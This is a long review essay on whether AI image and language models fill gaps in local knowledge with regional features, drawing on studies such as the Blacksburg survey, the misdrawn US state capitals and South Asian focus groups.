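Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, separately counted captions by country in five image-text collections, using lists of country names, nationalities and cities. The top three countries had 27% to 38% of the captions that could be matched to a country, and a country's share of captions had an average correlation of 0.78 with its share of world GDP. In one collection, CC12M, Nayeem and Rafiei ranked Iceland first, while Basu and colleagues found the US and the UK in front. Differences in method or in the choice of captions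 could explain this. The ranking of a single country is evidently less reliable than the general tilt towards rich ones.

The regional origin of web text is harder to determine. *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) tried to assign regions to 30.9 billion documents using their web addresses and succeeded for about a quarter of them. British English had 1.33 billion documents, and Chichewa from Malawi had 546. A web address indicates where a page comes from, not what it is about, so a British hiker's blog about Malawi would count as British. Even the most confident labels matched the page's declared region only 41% of the time. In about a third of the language and region combinations studied closely, more than half the documents came from a single website, so a large number of documents may still represent few sources.

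All these figures are for countries or regions. Canada is among the three best-represented countries in the captions, but we can infer little from that about how many captions mention Sydney.

### How many pictures are enough

*How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) estimates how many training pictures an image model needs before it can reproduce a particular face or art style. The researchers studied three versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose training data was public. They used four sets of 400 people or styles. For each person or style, they estimated the number of training pictures, generated 1,000 images, and used a specialised program to measure how closely these resembled the real pictures. They then ranked the people or styles by picture count and looked for the point where the resemblance jumped.

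For the models trained on 2.3 billion English captions, this "imitation threshold" was 112 pictures for classical art styles, 198 for modern styles, 234 for politicians and 364 for celebrities. For a later version trained on a larger collection, it ranged from 185 to 527. When people judged a sample of the images, their view of which faces the model could reproduce matched the threshold 82.5% of the time.

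Verma and colleagues didn't test places, so their threshold of a few hundred pictures may not apply to towns, and some of their exceptions suggest that places could be harder. The model drew one celebrity, Cacee Cobb, badly even though she had 706 pictures, well above the threshold, because she was alone in only six of them. Hokie Stone may have the same problem, because it usually appears behind something else, such as graduating students. Counts can also be too low when a name has more than one spelling. Thandiwe Newton seemed to have only 172 pictures, yet the model drew her well, because another 12,177 appeared under the spelling "Thandie".

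Verma and colleagues also didn't examine what the model generated when it fell short of the threshold. If it gave obscure politicians the faces of better-known ones from the same country, that would resemble regional substitution, but a blank, average face would be generic filler.

### When a high count doesn't help

The number of times a name appears in a corpus does not always match how often the text refers to the thing it names. In *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, Naous and Xu (2025) had language models pick out the place, dish or person mentioned in short texts. They used 58,086 Arab and Western names, in Arabic and in English, and used a large public web corpus to estimate how common each was in training data.

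The models did poorly on Arab names that appeared fewer than ten times. They also did poorly on names that appeared more than a million times, and worse in Arabic than in English. They did best on names that appeared roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times. Many of the most common names are also ordinary Arabic words. "Makloube", for example, is a rice dish, but the word also means "flipped". For frequent Arab place names, even the largest models were barely 70% accurate on those with another meaning, compared with nearly 90% on the rest.

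Other languages written in Arabic script add to the confusion: the name of the Moroccan town of Ouazzane is also the Persian word for "weight". The problem mostly disappeared in English, where these names have no second meaning. The task was to recognise names in text, not recall facts about them, so the study doesn't show what a model would invent about Ouazzane. It does show that counting the name would greatly overstate how much the model has read about the town, just as counting "Sydney" would for Sydney, Nova Scotia.

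Even training on local text may not be enough for a model to learn local facts. *SDUs DAISY* (2026) tested models on questions about Danish culture drawn from Wikipedia. All of them did poorly, though their training data almost certainly included Danish Wikipedia.

### Does OLMo-7B speak for later models?

Li and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on a slightly newer version, OLMo-7B-0424. Cultures with more documents again had more memorised items, with correlations of 0.83 for food and 0.59 for clothing, although they used only ten cultures. Filler items that were more common again spread to more cultures. They did not repeat the analysis of borrowing, and no one appears to have done so on a model from 2025 or 2026, although tools for it exist. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), a study of moral reasoning, used OLMoTrace to match phrases written by OLMo-2-32B, a larger successor,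 to that model's training documents.

There are reasons to expect different proportions today. Naous and Xu found that larger models recognised more of the names, including the ambiguous ones, and a model that knows more about Yemen should borrow fewer regional features. Current models also go through far more training after pretraining. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to tag 5.6 million training examples for cultural content. The model tagged 65% of the sample from a pretraining corpus, 12% of the prompts in a set of instruction data and 0.8% of those in a set of reasoning problems.

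The 65% is probably too high for a mainly English model, since Sahu and colleagues drew equal samples from most languages. Human annotators also often disagreed about what counted as cultural, but the decline is too steep for these problems alone to account for it. Later training of this kind could leave a model's local knowledge in place but change how often the model uses it, and pretraining counts would not show that.

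### What counting can't establish

All the correlations come from observing finished models. Well-documented cultures differ from others in many ways besides document count, including wealth and how much of the material is in English, and any of these might affect what a model learns. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that their question is causal. Answering it properly would require training a series of models with different numbers of pictures of the same person, which they estimate could cost $10 million for one person with 100,000 pictures. They instead assumed that the people in a set were interchangeable and that every picture taught the model equally. The second assumption fails for celebrities in group photos.

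Two recent papers changed the training data directly. *Rewriting History* (2025) added or removed documents relevant to a fact, chosen partly because key terms appeared together in them. Adding documents consistently promoted learning and removing them suppressed it, but models failed to learn some facts despite the additions and still learned others despite the removals. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) continued training existing models on documents with updated facts. The best predictor of whether a model learned a new fact was how often the name had appeared in earlier training, and for some rare names, no model ever learned the facts. A few new pages about Sydney might therefore help a model less than the same number about Halifax.

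Neither paper tested borrowing. A direct test would be to train two small models on the same text, but remove most of the documents about Halifax from one model's training set. If the theory is right, that model should put fewer lighthouses in Sydney, even though both models were trained on the same amount of text about Sydney.

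## Generated images compared by machine

Few developers publish their training data, but anyone can have an image model draw the same town hundreds of times. If the model fills gaps with regional features, its pictures of an obscure town should resemble its pictures of better-known towns nearby. Such a study can involve tens of thousands of pictures, so researchers usually use a program to compare them.

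### How the comparison works

A neural network first converts each picture into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. During its training on a large collection of photographs, the network learned to give similar lists to pictures with similar contents and layout. The program then works out the average embedding for each place, *μ*, and the covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each number varies between pictures and which numbers vary together. The Fréchet distance between places 1 and 2 is

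*d* = ‖*μ*₁ − *μ*₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The first term is the squared distance between the two averages. The rest measures how differently the two sets vary, where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If an embedding were a single number, the formula would reduce to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose that number measured greenery. Town A averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and town B averages 13 with a standard deviation of 6, so the distance between them is 3² + 4² = 25. Town C, which averages 15 with a standard deviation of 2, is also 25 from town A. We can't tell from the distance alone that B is a little greener than A and much more varied, while C is much greener and equally varied.

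A small distance means that the network's embeddings of two sets of pictures are similar on the whole. It doesn't mean that either set is accurate, because the calculation uses no real photographs. A place-specific detail may also have little effect on the embeddings. If a model drew Blacksburg's university buildings in brick instead of Hokie Stone, the road, trees and sky would stay the same, and so would most of the embedding.

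### Audits of whole regions, 2023

The early audits compared countries or continents. Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, tested DALL·E 2 and the first version of Stable Diffusion on everyday scenes. They generated 250 pictures for a prompt with no country, such as "a library", and 250 for the same prompt with a country added, such as "a library in Brazil", then measured the distance between the average embeddings of the two sets. They used 12 countries, the two most populous on each continent except Antarctica. For most scenes, the pictures for the United States and Germany were closest to those with no country, while the pictures for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Papua New Guinea were among the farthest. This suggests a Western default, but it doesn't show that the distant pictures were wrong, since a wedding in Papua New Guinea ought to look different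 from an American one.

Hall, Ross and colleagues (2023), in *DIG In*, compared generated images with real photographs. One of their two reference collections had 180 pictures of each of 27 objects from each of six world regions, taken by people who lived there. They measured realism as the share of generated pictures whose embeddings fall close to some real picture from the region, and diversity as the share of real pictures that have a generated picture close by. They chose not to rely on the Fréchet distance because it merges quality and variety into one score. They tested five models in May and June 2023. The models did worse on both measures for Africa and West Asia than for Europe, and naming a region or country in the prompt could reduce the variety of the pictures. A later version of one model scored lower than an earlier version trained on less data.

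Using real photographs makes this a better test of accuracy, but the test can't detect regional substitution. A picture counts as realistic for Africa if it resembles any of the African photographs, so a model that drew Nigerian houses for every African country could score well on realism.

### Fifty states and fifty capitals

The 2026 version of *AI's Blind Spots*, by Beneduce, Luca and Lepri, looks at much smaller areas. They gave two open models, FLUX 1-schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5-Large, the prompt "A photorealistic high-resolution street-view photo of" followed by a place name. The places were the 50 US states, their 50 capitals and simply "USA". Each model produced 150 pictures per prompt, 15,150 in all. They embedded the pictures with the DINO-v2 network, calculated the Fréchet distance between every pair of states and every pair of capitals, and used a program to group the closest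 places.

Many of the groups match geographic regions. FLUX put Arizona, Nevada, New Mexico and Utah together, and six Midwestern states in another group. Stable Diffusion grouped Alabama, Louisiana, Mississippi and the Carolinas. But FLUX also paired California with Florida, perhaps because of palm trees, and put West Virginia with Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont, perhaps because of wooded hills. The capitals grouped more by size and type than by region. FLUX put Atlanta, Austin, Denver, Indianapolis and Oklahoma City together, and paired Honolulu with Phoenix. So the model's nearest substitute for a town may be a similar town far away.

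Neighbouring states also look alike in reality, so showing that these groups come from a regional prior would require real street photographs. If the generated pictures of Arizona and New Mexico were closer together than real photographs of the two states, the model would be blending them. Beneduce, Luca and Lepri acknowledge that DINO-v2 doesn't measure geographic correctness and suggest comparing the pictures with photographs of known location. They don't report the distance between two batches of pictures from the same prompt. That figure would help because even those batches would be some distance apart, since 150 pictures are too few to estimate accurately how several hundred numbers vary together.

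The images generated from the prompt "USA" showed much less variety than the country has. In FLUX, the closest state to "USA" was New Jersey, at a distance of 332, and the farthest was Hawaii, at 2,595. In Stable Diffusion, Illinois was closest at 414 and Arizona farthest at 3,353. Beneduce, Luca and Lepri describe the "USA" pictures as a metropolitan stereotype that leaves out deserts, the tropics, the frontier and small towns. "Metropolitan" may be a little too strong, since the capitals closest to "USA" in FLUX include Madison, Jackson and Little Rock, and Mississippi was closer than 37 other states. The distance also doesn't simply reflect how well known a state is, since California, the most populous, ranked 46th of 50 in closeness in FLUX.

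Pictures from a prompt that names only the country show what a model might draw if it recognised that a town was American and knew nothing else about it. They aren't substitutions themselves, because the prompt leaves no local gap to fill. If models fill gaps with national or regional features, pictures of a very obscure state capital should be close to those for "USA", or at least to those of its own state. The pictures of small capitals that the models got wrong were not close to "USA" at all.

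### Capitals with famous names

Beneduce, Luca and Lepri found that FLUX misdrew Frankfort, Montpelier, Pierre and Dover. The pictures of the first three formed a separate group and shared European architectural features. Stable Diffusion had trouble with Pierre, Bismarck, Dover and Olympia, and gave Olympia buildings in an ancient Greek style. The table ranks these capitals by distance from "USA", with 50 the farthest. It includes Juneau, which neither model is reported to have misdrawn, for comparison.

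| Capital | Better-known bearer of the name | Rank in FLUX | Rank in Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfort, Kentucky | Frankfurt, Germany | 50, misdrawn | 30 |
| Montpelier, Vermont | Montpellier, France | 46, misdrawn | 38 |
| Pierre, South Dakota | A French first name | 47, misdrawn | 47, misdrawn |
| Dover, Delaware | Dover, England | 48, misdrawn | 50, misdrawn |
| Bismarck, North Dakota | Otto von Bismarck, German chancellor | 37 | 48, misdrawn |
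| Olympia, Washington | Olympia, Greece | 38 | 49, misdrawn |
| Juneau, Alaska | None | 41 | 46 |

These look like mix-ups with famous namesakes. Greek temples in images of Olympia are hard to explain any other way, and Juneau, which is about as small as Frankfort but has no famous namesake, came out plausibly. Beneduce, Luca and Lepri more cautiously suggest ambiguous names as one possible cause, along with a shortage of pictures and uneven representation in the training data.

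An ambiguous name can't be the whole cause, because the same name misled one model and not the other. Stable Diffusion put Frankfort in a group with seven other capitals, including Augusta and Tallahassee, and FLUX put Olympia with Jefferson City, Missouri. Perhaps a model draws on the namesake only when it has learned too little about the American town, in which case low representation would matter here as it does in regional substitution.

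Pierre differs slightly because no famous city shares its name. The model may have taken the word as a sign of France and drawn an ordinary French or European street, which would mean it used a regional prior for the wrong region.

These errors count against a purely regional account, in which the model would have drawn Pierre as a typical Great Plains town. They also show how groupings can mislead. Stable Diffusion's images of Pierre and Bismarck, the capitals of neighbouring South and North Dakota, formed a group by themselves. The researchers list both among the failures, although the grouping looks like good regional knowledge on a map. The distances couldn't reveal these failures, so someone had to look at the pictures.

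The prompts gave only the capitals' names, though many users would type "Pierre, South Dakota". Adding the state would be an easy way to test whether the name caused the European buildings. If a generic prairie town with none of Pierre's own features replaced them, that would also be evidence for the regional prior. The study can't show how often either model used generic regional features for the other capitals, because an ordinary street in the right part of the country would not have stood out as an error.

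### Six countries, and no country

In *Exposing Blindspots*, Seo, Choi and colleagues (2026) had five open models generate images both for China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria and the United States and with no country named. The images covered 36 kinds of subject, from houses and staple foods to brides and grooms, each in "traditional", "modern" and unspecified versions. The researchers embedded the images with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and clustered them automatically. Two countries count as similar if their images fall into the clusters in similar proportions.

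The most similar images were those generated for the United States and those generated with no country named, at 0.892. China and Korea came next at 0.888, followed by Kenya and Nigeria at 0.864. The pattern was much the same in all five models. The images for the United States and for no country also tended to look modern. So when a prompt doesn't mention a place, these models draw something close to the United States, as DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion did in 2023.

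A regional prior would predict the two other pairs. Kenya and Nigeria are on opposite sides of Africa, about as far apart as Lisbon and Moscow, so their similarity suggests a prior for a very large region. Seo and colleagues illustrate errors such as a safari setting for Nigeria, which would suit Kenya better, and a mixture of Chinese and Japanese styles. They conclude that the models make it harder to tell culturally distinct neighbours apart.

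The scores alone can't establish that. Before sorting the pictures, Seo and colleagues reduced each embedding to two numbers, which may have removed the differences between Korean and Chinese dress. They also had no real photographs to show how similar the countries should be. Most of the six countries have no close neighbour in the set. India was often closest to the United States or to no country, which doesn't fit a regional account, but the set didn't include Pakistan or Bangladesh for comparison.

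Seo and colleagues also tested models that edit existing pictures, asking them five times in a row to make a picture represent a given subject in a given country. CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, stayed level or rose slightly, while ratings by reviewers from each country fell sharply. In another test, they asked the models to change a picture into a national style, such as Nigerian. The models kept the original layout and added flags, a different palette or generic props, but often left the buildings, clothes and signs nearly unchanged. They also tended to turn pictures for countries other than the United States into drawings or paintings. A flag may help a picture match the word "Nigeria", which could explain why CLIPScore did not fall with the reviewers' ratings.

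Seo and colleagues then built an automatic scoring method that retrieves the subject's Wikipedia entry, generates yes-or-no questions about the subject and has another model answer them from the picture. When the method was used to rank the original picture and three edited versions, its top choice matched the human reviewers' 73.8% of the time and its bottom choice matched theirs 83.7% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Automatic scoring can therefore detect cultural errors if it has facts to check against.

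### Which features the models repeat

*GeoDiv* (Basu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) identifies specific features that images share, which a distance between two sets of images can't do. It used a vision-language model to answer questions about 160,000 images of ten everyday things in 16 countries. The questions covered details such as the material of a house or the surface of a road. In a sample, the model's answers matched those of human annotators 86% of the time. In Stable Diffusion 3.5's images, 99% of Egyptian houses were stone and 88% of British ones were brick. Across the four image models, 77% of cars in Nigeria were on dirt or gravel roads, while 85% of those in the United States were on paved ones.

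Figures like these are easier to compare with reality than a Fréchet distance. Many houses in Egypt are made of concrete and brick, so the 99% for stone looks more like a national cliché than a regional feature. A model that draws nearly every Egyptian house in stone can also show little of how Egyptian towns differ.

### One city in detail

Liu and colleagues did the equivalent for a single city. They identified by hand the main landmark in each of the 30 pictures of Vienna from each model, then measured how varied the landmarks were with two formulas from ecology. The Hill number, in one common form, is 1 divided by the chance that two pictures drawn at random show the same landmark. If the 30 pictures were split equally between five landmarks, it would be 5. The Leinster–Cobbold number also takes account of how alike the landmarks are, and is 1 divided by the average similarity of two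 pictures drawn at random. Two pictures of the same landmark have a similarity of 1. For different landmarks, Liu and colleagues calculated the similarity as 1/(1 + the number of steps between them in Wikidata's classification). St. Stephen's Cathedral and the Karlskirche, another church, are three steps apart and have a similarity of 0.25. The cathedral and the State Opera are four steps apart and have a similarity of 0.2.

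GPT Image 1 drew St. Stephen's in 29 of 30 pictures and the Karlskirche in the other, for a Hill number of about 1.07 and a Leinster–Cobbold number of 1.05. GPT Image 1.5, a newer model, drew St. Stephen's 18 times and three other landmarks a total of 12 times, for scores of about 2.4 and 1.8. Variety didn't increase steadily with newer models. DALL·E 2, the oldest, spread its pictures most evenly among Vienna's landmarks, and GPT Image 1 had the least variety.

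DALL·E 2 was also the least accurate. Ten of its 30 pictures had no identifiable Vienna landmark in the foreground, and five of those seemed to show buildings in other European cities: Milan Cathedral, the town hall in Brussels, Ulm Minster, the Fisherman's Bastion in Budapest and Smolny Cathedral in St Petersburg. One DALL·E 3 picture showed Dresden. All 120 pictures from the newer GPT systems had a Vienna landmark as the main one.

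The older models' errors come close to regional substitution, since most of the buildings are in central or western Europe. But under the theory, features of well-documented places should appear in images of less documented ones, and Ulm is surely less well documented than Vienna. The model may have confused Ulm Minster with St. Stephen's because both are Gothic churches with tall spires. The buildings may also have been misidentified, since the researchers relied partly on Google's image search to name them, and a roughly drawn Gothic church could match several real ones.

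The newer systems have the opposite problem of repeating a correct detail until it becomes a cliché. This may happen less with the small towns considered here, which often have no landmark as famous as St. Stephen's. The Vienna results are therefore weak evidence about whether newer models have stopped borrowing features for less well-known places.

In many commercial systems, some of the clichés come from the language model that rewrites the prompt. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, collected the rewritten prompts from DALL·E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5 for 280 everyday scenes, with no country and in 31 combinations of language and country or region. The rewriting changed prompts about the United States least and added a narrow set of stereotyped words to many of the others. They then gave the original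 and rewritten prompts to two open image models that don't rewrite prompts, and found that the rewriting caused some of the stereotyping in the pictures, though they tested this only with English prompts for the United States, Britain, Australia and India. Rewriting can't be the main cause in Vienna, because DALL·E 2, which received the prompt as typed, also drew St. Stephen's more often than anything else.

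### The newest generators

Most of these models are no longer current. FLUX 1-schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5 date from 2024, and the newest generator in the Vienna study is from December 2025. *GenOlympiad* (October 2026) compared newer ones, including GPT-Image-2.5 and Nano Banana 2, on skills such as rendering text and following the laws of physics. There doesn't appear to be a published test of how any late-2026 generator draws small towns or little-documented countries, with or without a web search.

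Researchers have tested image generators that search before drawing, but on other subjects. Li, Qin and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 prompts for *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild* about things that first appeared in the news in July 2026, including products, clothes and sports kits. Even with GPT-6 Astra doing the searching, the best existing system found a correct reference picture for only about half of the prompts. Searches often returned something else with the same name, such as the poster for an older film. A search for "Pierre" or "Sydney" could also return the wrong namesake, so searching may not remove these errors.

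WorldGenBench, which *ToolArtist* (2026) used to test Nano Banana Pro and other systems, comes closer to the subject. Each prompt has a checklist of things the picture should contain, which can include local architecture, landmarks and vegetation. But the score depends only on whether those items are there. If a picture of Sydney, Nova Scotia, had a lighthouse where the giant fiddle should be, the missing fiddle would lower the score, but the lighthouse would not affect it.

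## Generated images judged by people who know the place

Someone looking at generated pictures of Frankfort, Kentucky, noticed European-looking streets that machine comparison had not revealed. Residents can do more than a careful stranger because they also notice what is missing. Researchers have asked residents to judge pictures of their towns, countries and regions, and a few of these studies come close to testing whether models fill gaps in local knowledge with regional features.

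### One college town and three cities

The Blacksburg study, by Virginia Tech geographer Junghwan Kim and colleagues, appeared in *Technology in Society* in 2026. It compared the town (about 44,000 people) with Richmond (220,000), Virginia Beach (450,000) and Washington, D.C. The study used images from DALL·E 2, which OpenAI released in 2022, so the results describe a model several generations old.

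They organised the pictures around five elements that the planner Kevin Lynch used to describe how people picture a city. These are landmarks, paths (the routes people travel along), edges (boundaries such as shorelines), districts (areas with a character of their own) and nodes (squares and junctions where people gather).

The 129 participants scored each picture for realism and for how well it captured the place's identity. The researchers combined the two scores into one from 2 to 10, according to ScienceBlog's *Small Towns Are Vanishing From AI’s Imagination*. Landmark pictures averaged 5.0 for Blacksburg and 7.07 for the three larger places. The differences largely disappeared for the other four elements. In the Blacksburg pictures, participants saw oddly shaped buildings that match nothing in the town and a lake that doesn't exist.

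This pattern fits the prediction that a model should do better on what a town shares with its surroundings than on what sets it apart. A street in Blacksburg looks much like a street in many other towns. But a model that drew an ordinary American street for every town would get the same scores, passable on paths and districts and poor on landmarks. The rolling mountains are the only clearly regional feature anyone has reported in the pictures. The invented lake and the odd buildings don't belong to any identifiable place, so they aren't regional substitutions.

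People who had lived in Blacksburg for five years or more gave significantly lower scores than newer residents, which Kim attributes to their greater local knowledge. That is plausible, but it complicates the comparison between Blacksburg and Richmond. The researchers recruited largely through Virginia Tech, so many participants probably knew Blacksburg better. If knowing a place lowers the scores people give, some of the two-point gap could come from the raters. Having people from Richmond judge the Richmond images would remove this problem.

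The study also includes only one small town, Blacksburg. In WMRA's *AI may have limitations when illustrating smaller, rural cities* (2026), Kim says the model did worse for low-density, rural and low-income areas, and suggests that the decline of local news has left fewer pictures and stories of such places online. Four places are too few to separate the effects of population, density, income and news coverage. Blacksburg is a college town, and its students and staff may judge images of the campus more strictly than people elsewhere judge images of their city hall.

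### With and without the country's name

The largest early survey of this kind was done at the level of countries. Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023), in *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, recruited 540 people in 27 countries. They showed each person 80 pictures of ten common things, such as houses, roads, weddings and kitchens, half made by DALL·E 2 and half by Stable Diffusion. Half the prompts named the person's country and half named no country. People rated each picture from 1 to 5 for how well it reflected those things in their own surroundings.

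| Raters' country | No country in the prompt | Country in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.35 | 3.54 |
| India | 3.23 | 3.74 |
| Mexico | 2.59 | 3.83 |
| New Zealand | 2.23 | 3.10 |
| Latvia | 2.10 | 3.52 |
| Japan | 1.95 | 3.55 |
| Greece | 1.94 | 3.43 |
| Average of 27 countries | 2.39 | 3.49 |

When the prompt named no country, only the United States and India scored above 3. The United States result agrees with the machine comparisons, which found that pictures with no country named look most like those for the United States. India's high score is more surprising, and DALL·E 2 alone scored higher in India than in the United States. The scores correlated with population (0.64) but not with GDP per head (−0.03). India and the United States are by far the most populous countries in the survey, so they probably account for much of the correlation with population. The GDP result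 might change if the survey included more poor countries, as Basu and colleagues acknowledge. They approached residents of 88 countries but got enough answers from only 27, and South Africa was the only African country among them.

Naming the country in the prompt raised the score everywhere, by an average of 1.44 points for DALL·E 2 and 0.75 for Stable Diffusion. The gain was smallest in the United States, where the default images already fitted. This suggests that many of the wrong pictures came from a global default that naming the country could override, rather than from a lack of material about the country.

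A model can score highly without having learned what is specific to a country, though. With the country named, DALL·E 2 scored 4.11 in Latvia and 3.56 in the United States, although it must have trained on far more American pictures. Latvians may use the scale more generously, or they may have seen a house that would suit any country around the Baltic and agreed that it resembled the houses near them. Participants rated how closely images resembled their surroundings, so regional features that happened to fit would have scored as well as details specific to Latvia. The prompts also asked for a "typical" house or wedding, which discourages distinctive detail.

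### Indian features in pictures of Bangladesh

The most direct human evidence of regional substitution comes from South Asia. In *AI's Regimes of Representation*, Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023) held focus groups with 15 people from Pakistan, 13 from India and eight from Bangladesh. Each group met twice for 90 minutes. Between meetings, participants proposed subjects for images. The researchers turned these into 120 prompts and ran each on two of four image models. At the second meeting, each person examined four pictures for each of four or five prompts.

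Participants from Bangladesh and Pakistan said the models put Indian features into pictures of their countries. They also described several other kinds of error. The last column below is an interpretation because the researchers used different categories.

| Subject of the prompt | What participants saw | Closest outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladeshi Language Day | Hindi text instead of Bengali | Regional substitution |
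| Bangladesh Liberation War | Men in turbans, more like Indian soldiers | Regional substitution |
| "Deshi", a word for Bangladeshi people | Scenes resembling Rajasthan, in India | Regional or namesake substitution |
| Buildings of the Mughal empire, which ruled much of South Asia | Ottoman, Gulf or East Asian architecture | Substitution from similar places farther away |
| People eating street food in Lahore | White, Western-looking people | Global default |
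| Children eating street food in Varanasi | A town that could be anywhere | Generic filler |
| People spending their day in Peshawar | A dusty street with a few rickshaws | Stereotype |

The Hindi text is the best evidence in the table, because Bengali has its own script and Hindi points to India as the probable source. It is also a serious mistake for this subject, since Language Day commemorates people who died in 1952 demanding official status for Bengali. The turbans are weaker evidence, because men in many countries wear them. "Deshi" may involve a confusion of words as well as places, since an image model could easily treat it as the same word as the similar "Desi", which people in India and Pakistan use.

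The direction of the errors also fits the theory. Participants found images of well-known North Indian buildings, such as the Qutub Minar and the Red Fort, more accurate than images of the Baitul Mukarram, the national mosque of Bangladesh. Within India, they saw upper-caste North Indian culture used to represent other Indian cultures. When a prompt asked for a Dalit family (Dalits are at the bottom of the caste hierarchy) celebrating the festival of Diwali at home, a Dalit academic in the group saw upper-caste Hindu celebrations instead. So models can also borrow features from one social group to depict another in the same place, which geographic distance would not predict.

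Some of the complaints aren't about substitution. The prompt "South Asian family" produced people whose clothes looked Indian to the Pakistani and Bangladeshi participants, but that prompt doesn't name a country, and roughly three-quarters of South Asians live in India. Indian families would be common in a representative set of pictures, though not the only families shown.

Qadri and colleagues say that their study isn't a systematic evaluation of the models. They didn't count how often each error occurred or vary the wording of prompts to find out which words caused the errors, and each judgement rests on a handful of pictures. Many Bangladeshi and Pakistani participants expected the images to show India, because other media had long treated it as the default for the region, and some chose prompts to test for this. That expectation could make a sari look more Indian than it is, but it is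 much less likely to make a person who reads Bengali mistake Bengali writing for Hindi.

The participants also compared pictures only with their own country. The Indian group did not look at the pictures meant to show Bangladesh, so the study can't show whether Indians would have recognised the clothes and soldiers as their own.

### Hungarian embroidery and "European" streets

The design journal *Disegno*'s special issue on AI and Central Europe has two studies of the region, where many small countries lie close together. In the larger one, *Epistemic Cultural Flattening in Generative Visual AI* (2026), Iványi-Bitter, Bacsi and Szakács argue that a picture can match what people in general expect folk embroidery to look like while offering little that people from the culture would recognise as theirs. In one form of this, which they call ornamental drift, believable motifs turn into floral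 patterns common all over the world.

For one paper, evaluators who knew the relevant culture scored about 900 pictures of architecture, fine art and folk art from 1 to 7. Four open models had generated the pictures, and each came with two reference photographs from search engines. The 87 Hungarian pictures averaged 4.22 for technical quality and 1.92 for cultural fit. The exact gap is uncertain, because the paper also gives the four models average scores of between 2.49 and 2.78 for cultural fit in the Hungarian set, which can't average out at 1.92. On either set of figures, the evaluators rated the pictures much higher for technical quality than for cultural fit.

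Iványi-Bitter and colleagues describe six kinds of failure. The one closest to this subject is "generic-European substitution", in which the model answers a request for something Hungarian with postcard streets and familiar rooflines that suggest Europe in general. This resembles a regional prior for a whole continent, but it isn't a clear case of regional substitution because the streets don't belong to any particular better-known country. The paper doesn't report how often each kind of failure occurred.

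Place cues can be ambiguous here too. One prompt is for folk costume from Kalotaszeg, Hungary. The area is known for its Hungarian embroidery, but it has been part of Romania since 1920. If the model had drawn Romanian dress, it might have done so because Kalotaszeg is now in Romania.

Across the eight countries with complete data, pictures of well-documented cultures scored higher than those of poorly documented ones, such as Hungary, Bangladesh and Thailand. The differences were moderate and highly significant, but the gap in technical quality was about as large as the gap in cultural fit. Either the models draw Hungarian subjects less competently in every respect, or evaluators in some countries gave lower marks for everything. The second explanation is hard to rule out with only about three evaluators per culture.

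The other study, *The Paprika-Effect* (Keszeg, 2026), used Midjourney to make 80 pictures of models from 20 European countries, half in folk dress and half in contemporary clothes. In folk dress, the Hungarians had features that Keszeg describes as generally Slavic, although Hungarian isn't a Slavic language, and the Romanians looked "far-eastern". In contemporary clothes, the Hungarians looked much more like models in Western fashion photographs, and the effect was also weaker for the Romanians. Keszeg calls the work exploratory, and it relies on one person's reading of faces, which is a poor guide to where a feature comes from. It does suggest a hypothesis worth testing, that asking for something traditional makes a generative model more likely to fall back on regional features.

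Prompts for folk dress may also elicit stereotypes. *Synthetic Fast Food?* (2026), an audit of how generative AI portrays European countries, found mainly rural, traditional and often backward-looking imagery for Eastern and Central Europe. Such images could misrepresent modern Hungary without including any features from other countries.

### Newer models

In *CulturalFrames*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) tested more recent generators and asked raters to explain their scores. The researchers wrote 983 prompts about family life, greetings, etiquette, religion and festivals in ten countries, and generated 3,637 pictures with GPT-Image, Imagen 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Flux. Three people rated each picture. Nearly all raters were citizens who were born and raised in the relevant country and still lived there.

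Raters gave less than full marks for matching the prompt 44% of the time. In 68% of those cases, they objected to something the prompt mentioned, and in 49% to something it only implied, such as the sacred fire at a Hindu wedding. Some cases involved both. The words that raters most often marked as badly drawn included "Iranian" and "Brazilian", sometimes because the picture showed nothing specific to the country. An objection to something the prompt mentioned can therefore still be about a missing local detail.

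On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores for matching the prompt were 0.85 for GPT-Image, 0.79 for Imagen 3, 0.66 for Stable Diffusion and 0.63 for Flux. The better models made fewer errors, but country-level scenes are easier to generate than scenes of small towns, and all four models are now old.

Nayak and colleagues grouped the written comments by similarity and used a language model to summarise each group. For South Africa, the only African country in the set, raters complained of generic or Westernised pictures. Raters in Europe and South America struggled to find anything specific to their country, while those in Asia more often objected to stereotypes and to mistakes about traditions and religion. The summaries suggest that the models relied on generic filler, Western defaults and clichés. Borrowing from neighbouring countries isn't prominent in the summaries, but this is weak evidence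 against regional substitution, because a rater from Chile who finds nothing Chilean in a picture has no reason to add that it looks Peruvian.

### What outsiders accept

In *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024) tested whether local raters notice things that others miss. They collected more than 65,000 judgements from people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia. The pictures showed six kinds of object, including cars, cooking pots and shop fronts. Some were real photographs from the three regions and others were generated by two image models. One person from each region judged each picture. In one task, they chose every region that the object could have come from, then did the same for the background.

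With real photographs, people from the region recognised both object and background as local more often than outsiders did. With generated pictures, results were more mixed. Outsiders were more likely to accept a simple cooking pot as Southeast Asian, a plate of meat and potatoes as European, or a rough rural road as African, while people from those regions often rejected such pictures. When Hall and colleagues asked raters how they had decided, one in Europe cited undeveloped houses as a sign of Africa, and one in Southeast Asia looked for places that were "classy or elegant" to identify Europe.

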